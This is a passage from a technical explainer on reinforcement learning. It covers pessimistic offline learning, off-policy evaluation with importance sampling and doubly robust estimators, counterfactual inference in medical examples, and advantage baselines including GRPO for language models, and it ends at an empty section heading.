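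Suppose the data contain only the five-dollar bill, and the network has extrapolated a value of 10 for the ten-dollar bill. The penalty pushes the ten's value down with a strength of α times its softmax probability, which is 0.993 when the values are 10 and 5. The push continues after the ten's value falls below 5 and becomes weak only well below that, reaching 0.007α when the ten's value is 0. The extrapolated value was correct, but the penalty has lowered it below the value of the five, which is the mistake from the five-and-ten problem.

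The benefit is that the agent no longer acts on wild overestimates. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy does not exceed its true value. The proof covers tables, linear functions and some neural networks. On one dataset from a simulated hopping task, a common safeguard, taking the lower of two networks' estimates, overestimated the return by about 26 trillion. Taking the lowest of 20 still overestimated it by 885,000, while conservative Q-learning underestimated it by about 7. On a walking task with a mixture of random and expert data, conservative Q-learning scored 91.1, and none of the five methods it was compared with scored above 2.7.

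### When pessimism is safe

These methods are examples of pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty Γ(s,a) from each estimate. The penalty is larger where there is less data. We can bound how much an agent can lose through pessimism in a single choice if we assume that every true value lies within Γ of its estimate.

1. The true value of the chosen action is at least its pessimistic value.
2. The agent chose the action with the highest pessimistic value, so this is at least the pessimistic value of the best action.
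3. The pessimistic value of the best action is at most 2Γ below its true value, where Γ is the penalty for the best action.

The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however poorly the data cover the others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the general form of this result. Without pessimism, the guarantees it reviews require data that cover every policy the learner might consider, but a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

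Pessimism is therefore safe when someone competent gathered the data, since the data then includes the good actions. It is also reasonable when a bad guess would do much more harm than a missed opportunity. But if the best action is missing from the data, its penalty is large and the guarantee is very weak. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic learner avoids such an action "even if the true value in those regions might be high".

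Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with a two-armed bandit in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. One arm pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of that arm. If the penalty on the untried arm is large enough, the agent always pulls the familiar one, whatever the other pays. If the untried arm paid out 90% of the time, the agent would win about 50 times in 100 rounds instead of 90, and the low value it gave that arm would be a spurious counterfactual that the designers built in on purpose. Retraining on the agent's own records would not help, because they would again contain only pulls of the familiar arm.

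Ni and colleagues compare this agent with a Bayesian one, which maximizes its average return over the many environments consistent with the data. After deployment, the Bayesian agent briefly tries the unseen arm and then settles on the better arm. It loses a little return if the unseen arm is worse and gains a lot if it is better. It can do this only because it is allowed to experiment after training.

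*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found early evidence of this drawback in larger problems, where conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random behaviour in the data rose.

### Offline learning in 2025 and 2026

Most offline algorithms still use some form of pessimism, but researchers have recently disputed how much they need. Ni and colleagues extended their Bayesian approach to simulated control problems. Their agent learns several models of the environment and trains on simulated runs inside them, often 64 to 512 steps long. To estimate value, it adds up the predicted rewards in a run and uses the value network only for rewards after the last step. With γ = 0.99, the network's contribution is multiplied by 0.53 after 64 steps and by 0.006 after 512, so its overestimates matter much less. But errors in the models accumulate over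 a run, and the agent ends it when the models disagree too much.

On 33 standard datasets, this method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic algorithms and set new records on seven. On the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. These benchmarks therefore do not require explicit pessimism, but the method still has to detect where it lacks data.

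Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount. They used a simulated two-jointed arm that must bring its hand to the centre of a circle. They trained a network to give pessimistic values with the arm's shoulder at four points around the circle, then tested it with the shoulder at other points. When the pessimism was the same at all four training points, performance stayed close to optimal, even with values too low by ten times the maximum return. When the pessimism differed between those points, performance fell as it increased.

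This fits how agents use values, because their choices depend only on how the actions rank, so lowering the value of an inferior action does no harm. In offline learning, however, where the values are pessimistic depends on what the data covers, and real datasets rarely cover equivalent situations equally. Weltevrede and colleagues got the best results by also training the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of the same situation.

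### Testing the values of rejected actions

None of these results directly shows whether a network correctly ranks the actions it rejects. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by forcing trained agents to take those actions. The agent had to take its second-ranked action in a random fraction of states and took its top-ranked action in the rest. Korkmaz measured how much of its score the agent lost, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (a fall to the game's minimum score). Repeating this for fractions from 0 to 1 gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the loss. A second curve uses the lowest-ranked action instead. If the ranking is right, forcing the lowest-ranked action should lower the score more than forcing the second-ranked one.

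Korkmaz compared ordinary Double DQN agents with agents trained for robustness. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, can change which action a network prefers. Robustness training adds a penalty when a small change could do this. The areas in three Atari games, with standard errors, were:

| Game | Ordinary, second-ranked | Ordinary, lowest-ranked | Robust, second-ranked | Robust, lowest-ranked |
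|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 ± 0.04 | 0.398 ± 0.011 | 0.449 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.011 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 ± 0.009 | 0.393 ± 0.002 | 0.414 ± 0.015 | 0.345 ± 0.011 |
| Freeway | 0.302 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.010 | 0.351 ± 0.009 | 0.241 ± 0.007 |

The ordinary agents lost more from their lowest-ranked action than from their second-ranked one, as they should. The robust agents lost more from their second-ranked action in all three games, so they ranked the two actions in the wrong order. In *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz reports a similar contrast between ordinary training and another robustness method, RADIAL, in BankHeist and RoadRunner.

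Korkmaz also explains how robustness training could cause this. The penalty depends on the gap between the values of the preferred action and the next-best action, so training can reduce the penalty by raising the first value and lowering the second. The penalty does not preserve the order of the remaining actions. In a simplified environment with two states and three actions, if the true values in a state are 1, 0.20 and 0.15, changing them to 1.2, 0.16 and 0.18 can reduce the total loss, even though this overestimates the best action and reverses the order of the other two. In the Atari games, the robust agents also had higher value estimates than the ordinary agents while earning similar scores.

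Korkmaz concludes from these results that ordinary reinforcement learning has "inherent counterfactuality", and compares it with brain imaging studies in which one region encoded the values of both chosen and unchosen options. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the ordinary agents clearly placed their second-ranked action above their lowest-ranked one only in BankHeist and RoadRunner. In Freeway, the two areas differ by only 0.009, with standard errors of 0.007 and 0.010, so the test does not show that the agent could tell the two actions apart.

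Korkmaz's definition of an accurate ranking covers every action, but the experiments test only two ranks below the top. They also test the order of the values and not their size, so a network could pass with values that are far too high. Forcing an action in a large fraction of states also differs from what a Q-value describes, which is a single departure followed by the agent's preferred actions. The area under the curve combines both kinds of intervention.

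Korkmaz says that robustness training leaves rejected actions with random values. If so, the second-ranked and lowest-ranked actions should hurt performance about equally on average, but in every game the robust agents did worse with the second-ranked action. Korkmaz's other explanation, that the penalty specifically lowers the value of the closest competing action, fits this pattern better.

The agents in this test had probably tried most of the rejected actions during training, because agents of this type usually explore at random and change their preferences many times. The test therefore shows that, at least in two games, ordinary training can preserve useful values for actions the agent has stopped choosing, but it does not show that a network can value actions it has never taken.

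## How off-policy evaluation estimates a policy that was not run

Off-policy evaluation estimates how much reward a policy would earn, using only records of a different policy. The policy that gathered the records is the behaviour policy, π₀, and the policy being evaluated is the target policy, π₁. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) explains that running the target policy may be expensive, risky or unethical. A hospital, for example, can't try out a treatment rule on patients just to see how many survive. Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed record, but it searches for a good policy, whereas off-policy evaluation estimates the expected return of a given policy.

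### Reweighting the records

Suppose an agent has chosen between the five-dollar and the ten-dollar bill 100 times, taking the five with probability 0.9 and the ten with probability 0.1 each time. The log contains 90 fives and 10 tens, an average of $5.50 per round. The target policy always takes the ten.

Importance sampling gives each record a weight, which is the probability of the recorded action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy:

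ρ = π₁(a|s) / π₀(a|s)

The estimate is the average of ρ · r over the records. A five has weight 0/0.9 = 0, and a ten has weight 1/0.1 = 10. The ten records with tens contribute 10 × $10 = $100 each, or $1,000 in total, and dividing by 100 records gives the correct answer, $10.

A short proof shows that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Let R(s,a) be the average reward for action a in state s. The behaviour policy takes that action with probability π₀(a|s), so the expected value of a weighted reward is

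Σ_a π₀(a|s) · [π₁(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] · R(s,a) = Σ_a π₁(a|s) · R(s,a)

The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves the expected reward of the target policy. This cancellation requires π₀(a|s) to be above 0 for every action the target policy might take, a condition called coverage, or sometimes overlap.

If the behaviour policy had always taken the five, every record would have weight 0, and the estimated value of taking the ten would be $0. The greedy learner in the five-and-ten problem had the same wrong value for the ten. The estimate does not show that the log has no records of the ten being taken.

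Even with coverage, a single estimate can be far off. If the log contained 13 tens, the estimate would be $13, more than any bill on the table. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, so the estimate would be $1,300/130 = $10. Its estimates vary less but have some bias, which disappears as the number of records grows. If the log contains no tens, the result is 0/0, which is also what an agent gets when it conditions on an action it is certain not to take.

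### Why long sequences are difficult

For a sequence of decisions, the weight compares the probability of the whole run under the two policies. The probability of a run under a policy π is

P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · …

The P terms describe the environment and are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the weight of a run with H steps is the product ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_H. Importance sampling therefore needs no model of the environment, but it assumes that the environment would have responded to each action the same way under the target policy.

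These products can become very large. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the target policy always takes the same one. The weight of a run doubles with each matching action and drops to 0 at the first mismatch. After ten steps, only about one run in 1,024 has a nonzero weight, and that weight is 1,024. If every run has a return of exactly 1, the variance of a weighted return after H steps is 2^H − 1, or 1,023 for ten steps. With 1,000 recorded runs, the standard error is about 1, as large as the true value. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100,000 runs of ten steps, or 100 million runs of 20 steps.

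One improvement is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, because later actions cannot change an earlier reward. This slows the growth in variance but does not stop it. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps in medical simulations.

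### Predicting outcomes with a model

A direct estimator uses the log to fit either a model of the environment, in which it calculates the target policy's expected return, or the action values themselves. Its estimates usually vary less than those from importance sampling, and it can assign values to actions that the log doesn't contain. These values come from generalization, so they are subject to extrapolation error. Jiang and Li point out that the resulting bias is hard to measure from the data.

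Robotics researchers have compared such estimates with real outcomes. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a world model, a network that predicts video of what will happen when a robot acts, to evaluate six general-purpose robot policies in 90 sessions each. The model received the first image and a fixed sequence of the policy's actions and generated a video, which GPT-5 classified as a success or failure. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. Because the action sequence was fixed, this did not test how a policy would react to the model's predictions. *PlayWorld* (2026) includes runs in which policies do react to a model's predictions. With 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy, the correlation was 0.877.

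The correlation between estimated and true success rates stays the same if every estimate is too high by the same amount. *DreamTrue* (2026) used a simulator as the ground truth and found that the baseline predictions often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. In the best-fit line, the estimated success rate was 0.919 times the true rate plus 0.087, so a policy that never succeeded would have an estimated success rate of about 9%. The *DreamTrue* model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

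### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, each record gives

V̂(s) + ρ · (r − R̂(s,a))

Here R̂ is the model's estimate of the reward, and V̂(s) is the average of R̂ over the target policy's actions. Suppose the model wrongly values the ten at $8, so V̂ is 8. Each of the ten records with tens has a weight of 10, and the model's estimate is $2 too low, so each contributes a correction of $20. The fives have a weight of 0. The average correction is $200/100 = $2, which raises the estimate to $10.

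The doubly robust estimator also reduces the effect of chance. If the log contained 13 rewards of $10, importance sampling would give $13, but the doubly robust estimate would be $10.60, because the weights multiply an error of $2 instead of a reward of $10.

The name refers to cases in which the analyst also has to estimate π₀. The result is correct on average if either the action probabilities or the model is correct:

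- If the probabilities are correct, the average of ρ · R̂ equals the average of V̂, by the same cancellation as before. The model's predictions cancel, leaving the ordinary importance sampling estimate.
- If the model is correct, r − R̂ averages 0 for every action. The correction then averages 0 whatever the weights are, leaving V̂, which is correct.

If both the weights and the model are wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose the analyst believes the behaviour policy took the ten 20% of the time, when it actually did so 10% of the time. Each ten then has a weight of 5 instead of 10, and importance sampling gives $5. The doubly robust estimator with the $8 model gives 8 + (10 × 5 × 2)/100 = $9. The weights correct only half of the model's $2 error, so $1 remains.

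Jiang and Li extended the method from single decisions to sequences. They work backwards through each run and treat the reward at each step, plus the discounted estimate for the rest of the run, as the payoff of a single decision:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · (r_t + γV_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t))

If Q̂ and V̂ are 0 everywhere, this estimator becomes step-wise importance sampling. A good Q̂ removes much of the variance from the behaviour policy's random choices, but the variance can still be large when rewards or transitions are random. For long runs, *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) presents a version that replaces long products of action probabilities with density ratios, which compare how often the two policies visit each state.

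The records used for the correction should be separate from those used to fit the model or choose the target policy. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark for policies that allocate a limited budget, found that reusing records makes the estimates too optimistic. Of the methods it compared, doubly robust estimation was the most stable.

### What can go wrong

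An importance sampling estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The records cover every action the target policy might take, in the states where it might take it. A behaviour policy that always does the same thing in a given state usually violates this.
- The analyst knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities. A program can log them, but medical records contain only what the doctors did.
- No hidden factor influences both the actions and the rewards.
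- The environment would behave the same way if the target policy were in charge.

When the probabilities are unknown, analysts estimate them. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* describes a hospital study that estimated them by averaging the clinicians' recorded actions in each state. The researchers checked the estimated policy by comparing the death rate it implied with the actual death rate among patients they had set aside. This comparison can reveal a change in the clinicians' behaviour or a poor description of the states, but it does not rule out hidden factors, because even a confounded record can reproduce the death rate under the clinicians' own policy.

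A small example from Namkoong and colleagues shows how much damage a hidden factor can do. In medical terms, suppose half of all patients are robust and half are frail. Every robust patient survives and every frail patient dies, whether or not they receive a drug. The doctors can tell who is robust, but the records do not include this. At each decision, a robust patient has a 60% chance of receiving the drug and a frail patient has a 40% chance. Because the drug does nothing, the true survival rate is 50% under any policy. With unlimited records, importance sampling gives these survival rates instead:

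| Number of decisions | Always give the drug | Never give the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

At each decision, robust patients are 1.5 times as likely as frail ones to receive the drug, so among patients who received it ten times in a row, robust patients outnumber frail ones by about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰). Neither more records nor a doubly robust estimator would correct this bias, because the hidden factor distorts both the model and the weights.

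Learning from someone else's records does not always cause this problem. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program whose training began with games between human masters. Both players in Go can see the full state of the game on the board, so a learner that sees the board has the same information about the game as the masters had.

When there may be hidden factors, analysts can calculate a range for a policy's value instead of a single number. Namkoong and colleagues assume that a hidden factor changes the odds of an action by at most a factor Γ, and then find the best and worst values consistent with the records. If the hidden factor can affect every decision, the range soon becomes too wide to be useful, so they allow it to affect only one. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a patient arrives with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a simulation,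 their method could show that giving antibiotics was better even with Γ as high as 5.6, while a simpler method could show this only up to 1.75.

The assumption about the environment can fail even when the records are perfect. Suppose a navigation app sends a random 1% of drivers down a side street, and they arrive early. Importance sampling would give a high estimate for sending everyone down the side street, but doing so would jam it. Namkoong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that episodes do not affect one another. The assumption also fails in Newcomb's problem, because of the predictor's forecast.

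### An application in intensive care

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, applied off-policy evaluation to a medical question. Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first treat it with norepinephrine, but it is unclear when they should add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to add it from the records of 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals. They then evaluated the rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

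Weighted importance sampling estimated that the rule would earn 31 more units of reward than the doctors' decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients, while the doctors started it in 31%. For at least 56% of the patients, the rule recommended a drug that their doctors never started, so their records do not show what would have happened if the doctors had followed the rule.

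In a separate analysis, the odds of death were 19% lower when a patient's treatment agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is an association, and Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors could affect it.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, report that a hidden factor associated with both the treatment and death, by a ratio of 1.46 each, could explain the whole result. The study did not record several plausible candidates, including the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found a smaller and uncertain effect on mortality, with a relative risk of 0.95 and a confidence interval of 0.87 to 1.04. But these trials did not test this rule, and its timing could matter.

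Murray and colleagues also question the reward. Death subtracted 20 points, but repeated small rewards for lowering the norepinephrine dose could add up to more, so a higher estimated reward doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths. They conclude that off-policy evaluation is useful for generating hypotheses but cannot replace a test on new patients. The confidence interval of 15 to 52 accounts only for sampling error, so the case for the rule depends mainly on whether the records contain the important reasons for the doctors' decisions.

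### What would have happened in a single episode

Off-policy evaluation estimates an average, but a doctor reviewing a death may want to know whether that particular patient would have survived under a different treatment. This is a hindsight counterfactual, like the question about the football player who passed instead of shooting. A structural causal model extends that calculation to whole episodes. It describes each step with a function

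s′ = f(s, a, u)

where u, the noise, stands for everything that affects the next state apart from the current state and the action. Once u is fixed, nothing is random. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, infer the likely noise from the recorded episode, then run the functions again with the target policy's actions.

In one example, Alice chose between two job offers and later regretted her choice. The noise includes the working conditions at the two companies. Alice can infer these conditions from what she has since learned and use them to estimate how the other job would have gone at that particular company instead of at a typical one.

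Averaging such results over many recorded episodes also gives an off-policy estimate. It is unbiased if the model is correct, because the noise has the same distribution under every policy. Unlike ordinary simulation, this method takes its situations from real episodes, so the model does not have to generate realistic ones. Buesing and colleagues tested it on a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban in which the agent sees little of the board at once. The rules of movement are simple, but realistic puzzles are hard to generate. In their tests, inferring the puzzles from recorded episodes improved policy evaluation.

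For a single episode, however, even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities may not determine the answer, as with the two casinos. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
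| Alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the noise is a random number between 0 and 1, and each outcome occupies a section of that range as wide as its probability. The agent took the first action and got outcome 2. If the sections are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the random number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, outcome 2 occupies the range from 0 to 0.25 and outcome 3 the range from 0.25 to 0.5, so the agent would have got outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same reasoning gives outcome 4. Both orders produce the probabilities in the table.

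Oberst and Sontag argue that outcome 3 is implausible, because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. They propose counterfactual stability, a condition that allows the result to change only to an outcome whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It scores each outcome by adding random noise to the logarithm of its probability, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. In the example, keeping the noise and switching to the alternative action's probabilities gives a 77% chance that the result would still have been outcome 2 and a 23% chance that it would have been outcome 4. This third answer fits the data as well as the other two.

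*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) calculates bounds on counterfactual probabilities across all the models that fit the data, instead of choosing one model. In one small example, the Gumbel-max model gives two possible next states counterfactual probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, but the data alone allow anything from 0 to 1 for either. Assuming counterfactual stability and a similar plausibility condition narrows the ranges to exactly 0.4 and 0.6, but these conditions cannot be confirmed from the data.

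In larger simulations with both conditions, the bounds averaged 0.08 wide in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 wide in a more random version. Lally and colleagues also chose policies by their worst-case value within the bounds. In a sepsis simulation, policies chosen this way had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the bounds to cases where the transition probabilities are also uncertain.

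Single-episode counterfactuals can still help find errors in a policy. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, removed glucose levels and diabetes status from the records, and trained a policy on the remaining data. Weighted importance sampling, ordinary simulation in the learned model and counterfactual evaluation all rated this policy above the doctors' policy, although it was worse. They then looked at the 10% of patients who had died but who, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A doctor could find this error by comparing the predicted recovery with the patient's full chart.

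## How advantage estimation compares an action with its alternatives

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent takes an action and estimates its advantage, which is how much better the action was than usual. It then makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The agent sees the result of only one action at a time, so everything it knows about the alternatives comes from its estimate of what is usual.

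### The policy gradient

Start with a single decision. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, and R(a) is the average reward for action a. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_a π(a) · R(a)

The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which to change θ to increase J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so ∇J = Σ_a ∇π(a) · R(a). The agent can't calculate this sum, because it doesn't know R(a) for every action. But ∇π(a) equals π(a) · ∇log π(a), which gives

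∇J = Σ_a π(a) · ∇log π(a) · R(a)

This is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the agent can estimate it by acting. After each action, it multiplies the reward by ∇log π(a), the direction that makes that action more likely, and averages the results.

In a sequence of decisions, the environment's transition probabilities drop out of the gradient, as they do in importance sampling, because they don't depend on the policy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the standard form:

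g = E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · A(s_t,a_t)]

The action value or the run's total reward could replace the advantage A without changing the average estimate, but the estimates would be noisier.

### What a baseline does

A baseline is a number b that the agent subtracts from the reward. If b does not depend on the action, subtracting it changes the average update by

Σ_a π(a) · ∇log π(a) · b = b · ∇Σ_a π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

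because the probabilities always add up to 1. The estimate therefore stays unbiased. If b depended on the action, it could not move outside the sum, and the proof would fail.

In the five-and-ten problem, let θ be a single number that sets the probability p of taking the ten, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then ∇log π is 1 − p for the ten and −p for the five. With p = 1/2, the updates to θ are:

| Action | Reward | Update without a baseline | Update with a baseline of 7.5 |
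|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 | −2.5 | +1.25 |
| $10 | 10 | +5 | +1.25 |
| Average | 7.5 | +1.25 | +1.25 |

Without a baseline, taking the five makes the agent more likely to take it again, because its reward is positive. The agent improves only because taking the ten produces a larger update in the opposite direction. With a baseline of 7.5, taking either action shifts the policy toward the ten by the same amount, and the variance of the update falls from about 14 to 0.

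When the agent takes the five, it doesn't observe the reward for the ten. It compares its $5 with a baseline of $7.50, which is above $5 only because the agent takes the ten half the time. The baseline includes the actions not taken, but it weights each action by how often the policy takes it. If the agent took the ten once in 1,000 rounds, the baseline would be $5.005, and taking the five would seem only slightly worse than average. The average update, 5p(1 − p), would be about 0.005, which is 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5. At p = 0 it would be 0, and the agent would be stuck like the greedy learner.

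The average reward is not always the best baseline. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the one with the lowest variance. Since b does not affect the average update, it is enough to minimize the average of (∇log π)² · (r − b)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

b* = E[(∇log π)² · r] / E[(∇log π)²]

In the two-bill example, b* is 10(1 − p) + 5p, which weights each reward by the probability of the other action. If the agent takes the ten 90% of the time, b* is 5.5 and removes all the variance, whereas the average reward of 9.5 removes only about half. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the average action value is close to optimal, but its approximation treats the two factors in the update as independent, and in this example they are far from independent.

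### From one-step to generalized advantages

In a longer task, the usual baseline is the state value V(s), which a value network estimates. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate for each state and the return that followed. The simplest advantage estimate uses one real step and two of the network's values:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

In the column of five cells, an agent that tosses a coin for every move has a value of 0.378 in the middle cell and 0.670 in the lowest inner cell. When it moves down from the middle, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.670 − 0.378 = 0.225, which is the exact advantage of moving down. The agent does not have to try moving up as well, because the middle cell's value already averages over both moves.

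Suppose the network wrongly values the lowest inner cell at 0.1, and its other values are correct. Then δ for moving down is 0.09 − 0.378 = −0.288. This is lower than δ for moving up, which is −0.225, so the average update makes the better move less likely. Averaging over more runs would not correct this unless the network also improved. The agent could instead wait for the actual return and subtract only V(s_t). This estimate is correct on average even if the network is wrong about later states, but it varies with everything that happens after the action.

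Generalized advantage estimation combines the two approaches, using a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, this is the one-step estimate. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the return minus V(s_t). Suppose the agent moves down twice from the middle and earns the reward. With the faulty network, the two values of δ are −0.288 and 0.9. The estimated advantage of the first move is then −0.288 for λ = 0, 0.117 for λ = 0.5 and 0.522 for λ = 1. The higher λ is, the more the estimate depends on what happened in this run rather than on the network. Schulman and colleagues show that errors in the network can bias the gradient only when λ is below 1. They used the method to train simulated robots to run and to stand up from the ground.

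*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that value networks predicted true values poorly. Using their predictions as a baseline still reduced the variance of the gradient estimates somewhat compared with no baseline, but much less than using the true values would have.

### Comparing answers within a group

When researchers train a language model this way, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). On math problems, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial answer is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

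For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a value network and limits how much each update can change the policy. The value network is usually as large as the language model, and for a model with 7 billion parameters the network takes up 112 gigabytes of memory during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a value network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and their average score is the baseline. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each answer's score, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that answer.

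Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so subtracting it gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared deviation is 0.25, so the standard deviation is √0.25 = 0.5, and dividing by it gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. Other groups show what the division changes:

| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
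| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | all 0 | all 0 |

In GRPO, the alternatives are other complete answers that the model actually wrote. Comparing them shows which answers were better, but not which steps made them better. If an answer begins with a good idea and ends with an arithmetic error, GRPO makes both less likely.

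### Biases of group baselines

The group average includes the score of the answer being evaluated, so this baseline does depend on the action. In the group 1, 0, 0, 1, comparing a correct answer only with the other three would give it a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that including the answer's own score always multiplies the advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. This is harmless because a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

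Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes what the training maximizes. Training would otherwise maximize the model's average success rate, but *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the division makes the objective close to the average of arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. A gain of one percentage point then counts 2.3 times as much on a prompt the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Prompts it almost always solves get the same extra weight. On a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises the share of weight on very easy and very hard prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

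This extra weight can help. In a small controlled run, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled. But lucky guesses get the extra weight too. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. If that answer was a lucky guess, training strongly reinforces the faulty reasoning that preceded it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO leads to overconfidence in models that learn to predict uncertain outcomes, and that the division biases the advantages in a way that depends on the policy.

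GRPO also divides each answer's update by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this partly explains why answers grow longer during training, which others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. When they removed both divisions, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer and accuracy did not drop.

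Groups in which every answer has the same score produce no update. With eight answers per prompt, Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, examine the groups that remain. Suppose the model solves a prompt 10% of the time and writes four answers. The true advantage of a correct answer is 0.9, but any group with both correct and wrong answers has an average of at least 0.25, so the estimate is at most 0.75. For groups of two to eight answers, and success rates spread evenly within each range, they calculate that the estimate is too low:

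- more than 63% of the time for prompts with a success rate below one half;
- more than 78% of the time below one quarter;
- always below one eighth.

For easy prompts, the estimates are too high equally often.

This matters less for training than it may appear, because leaving out the groups that produce no update does not change the sum of the updates. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the average update over all groups is exactly (G − 1)/G times the true gradient, whatever the prompt's difficulty, when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. Yang and colleagues agree that the baseline is unbiased when all groups count. Their correction gives more weight to hard prompts and improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, but the extra weight might help even without a bias to correct.

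### Restarting from an intermediate step

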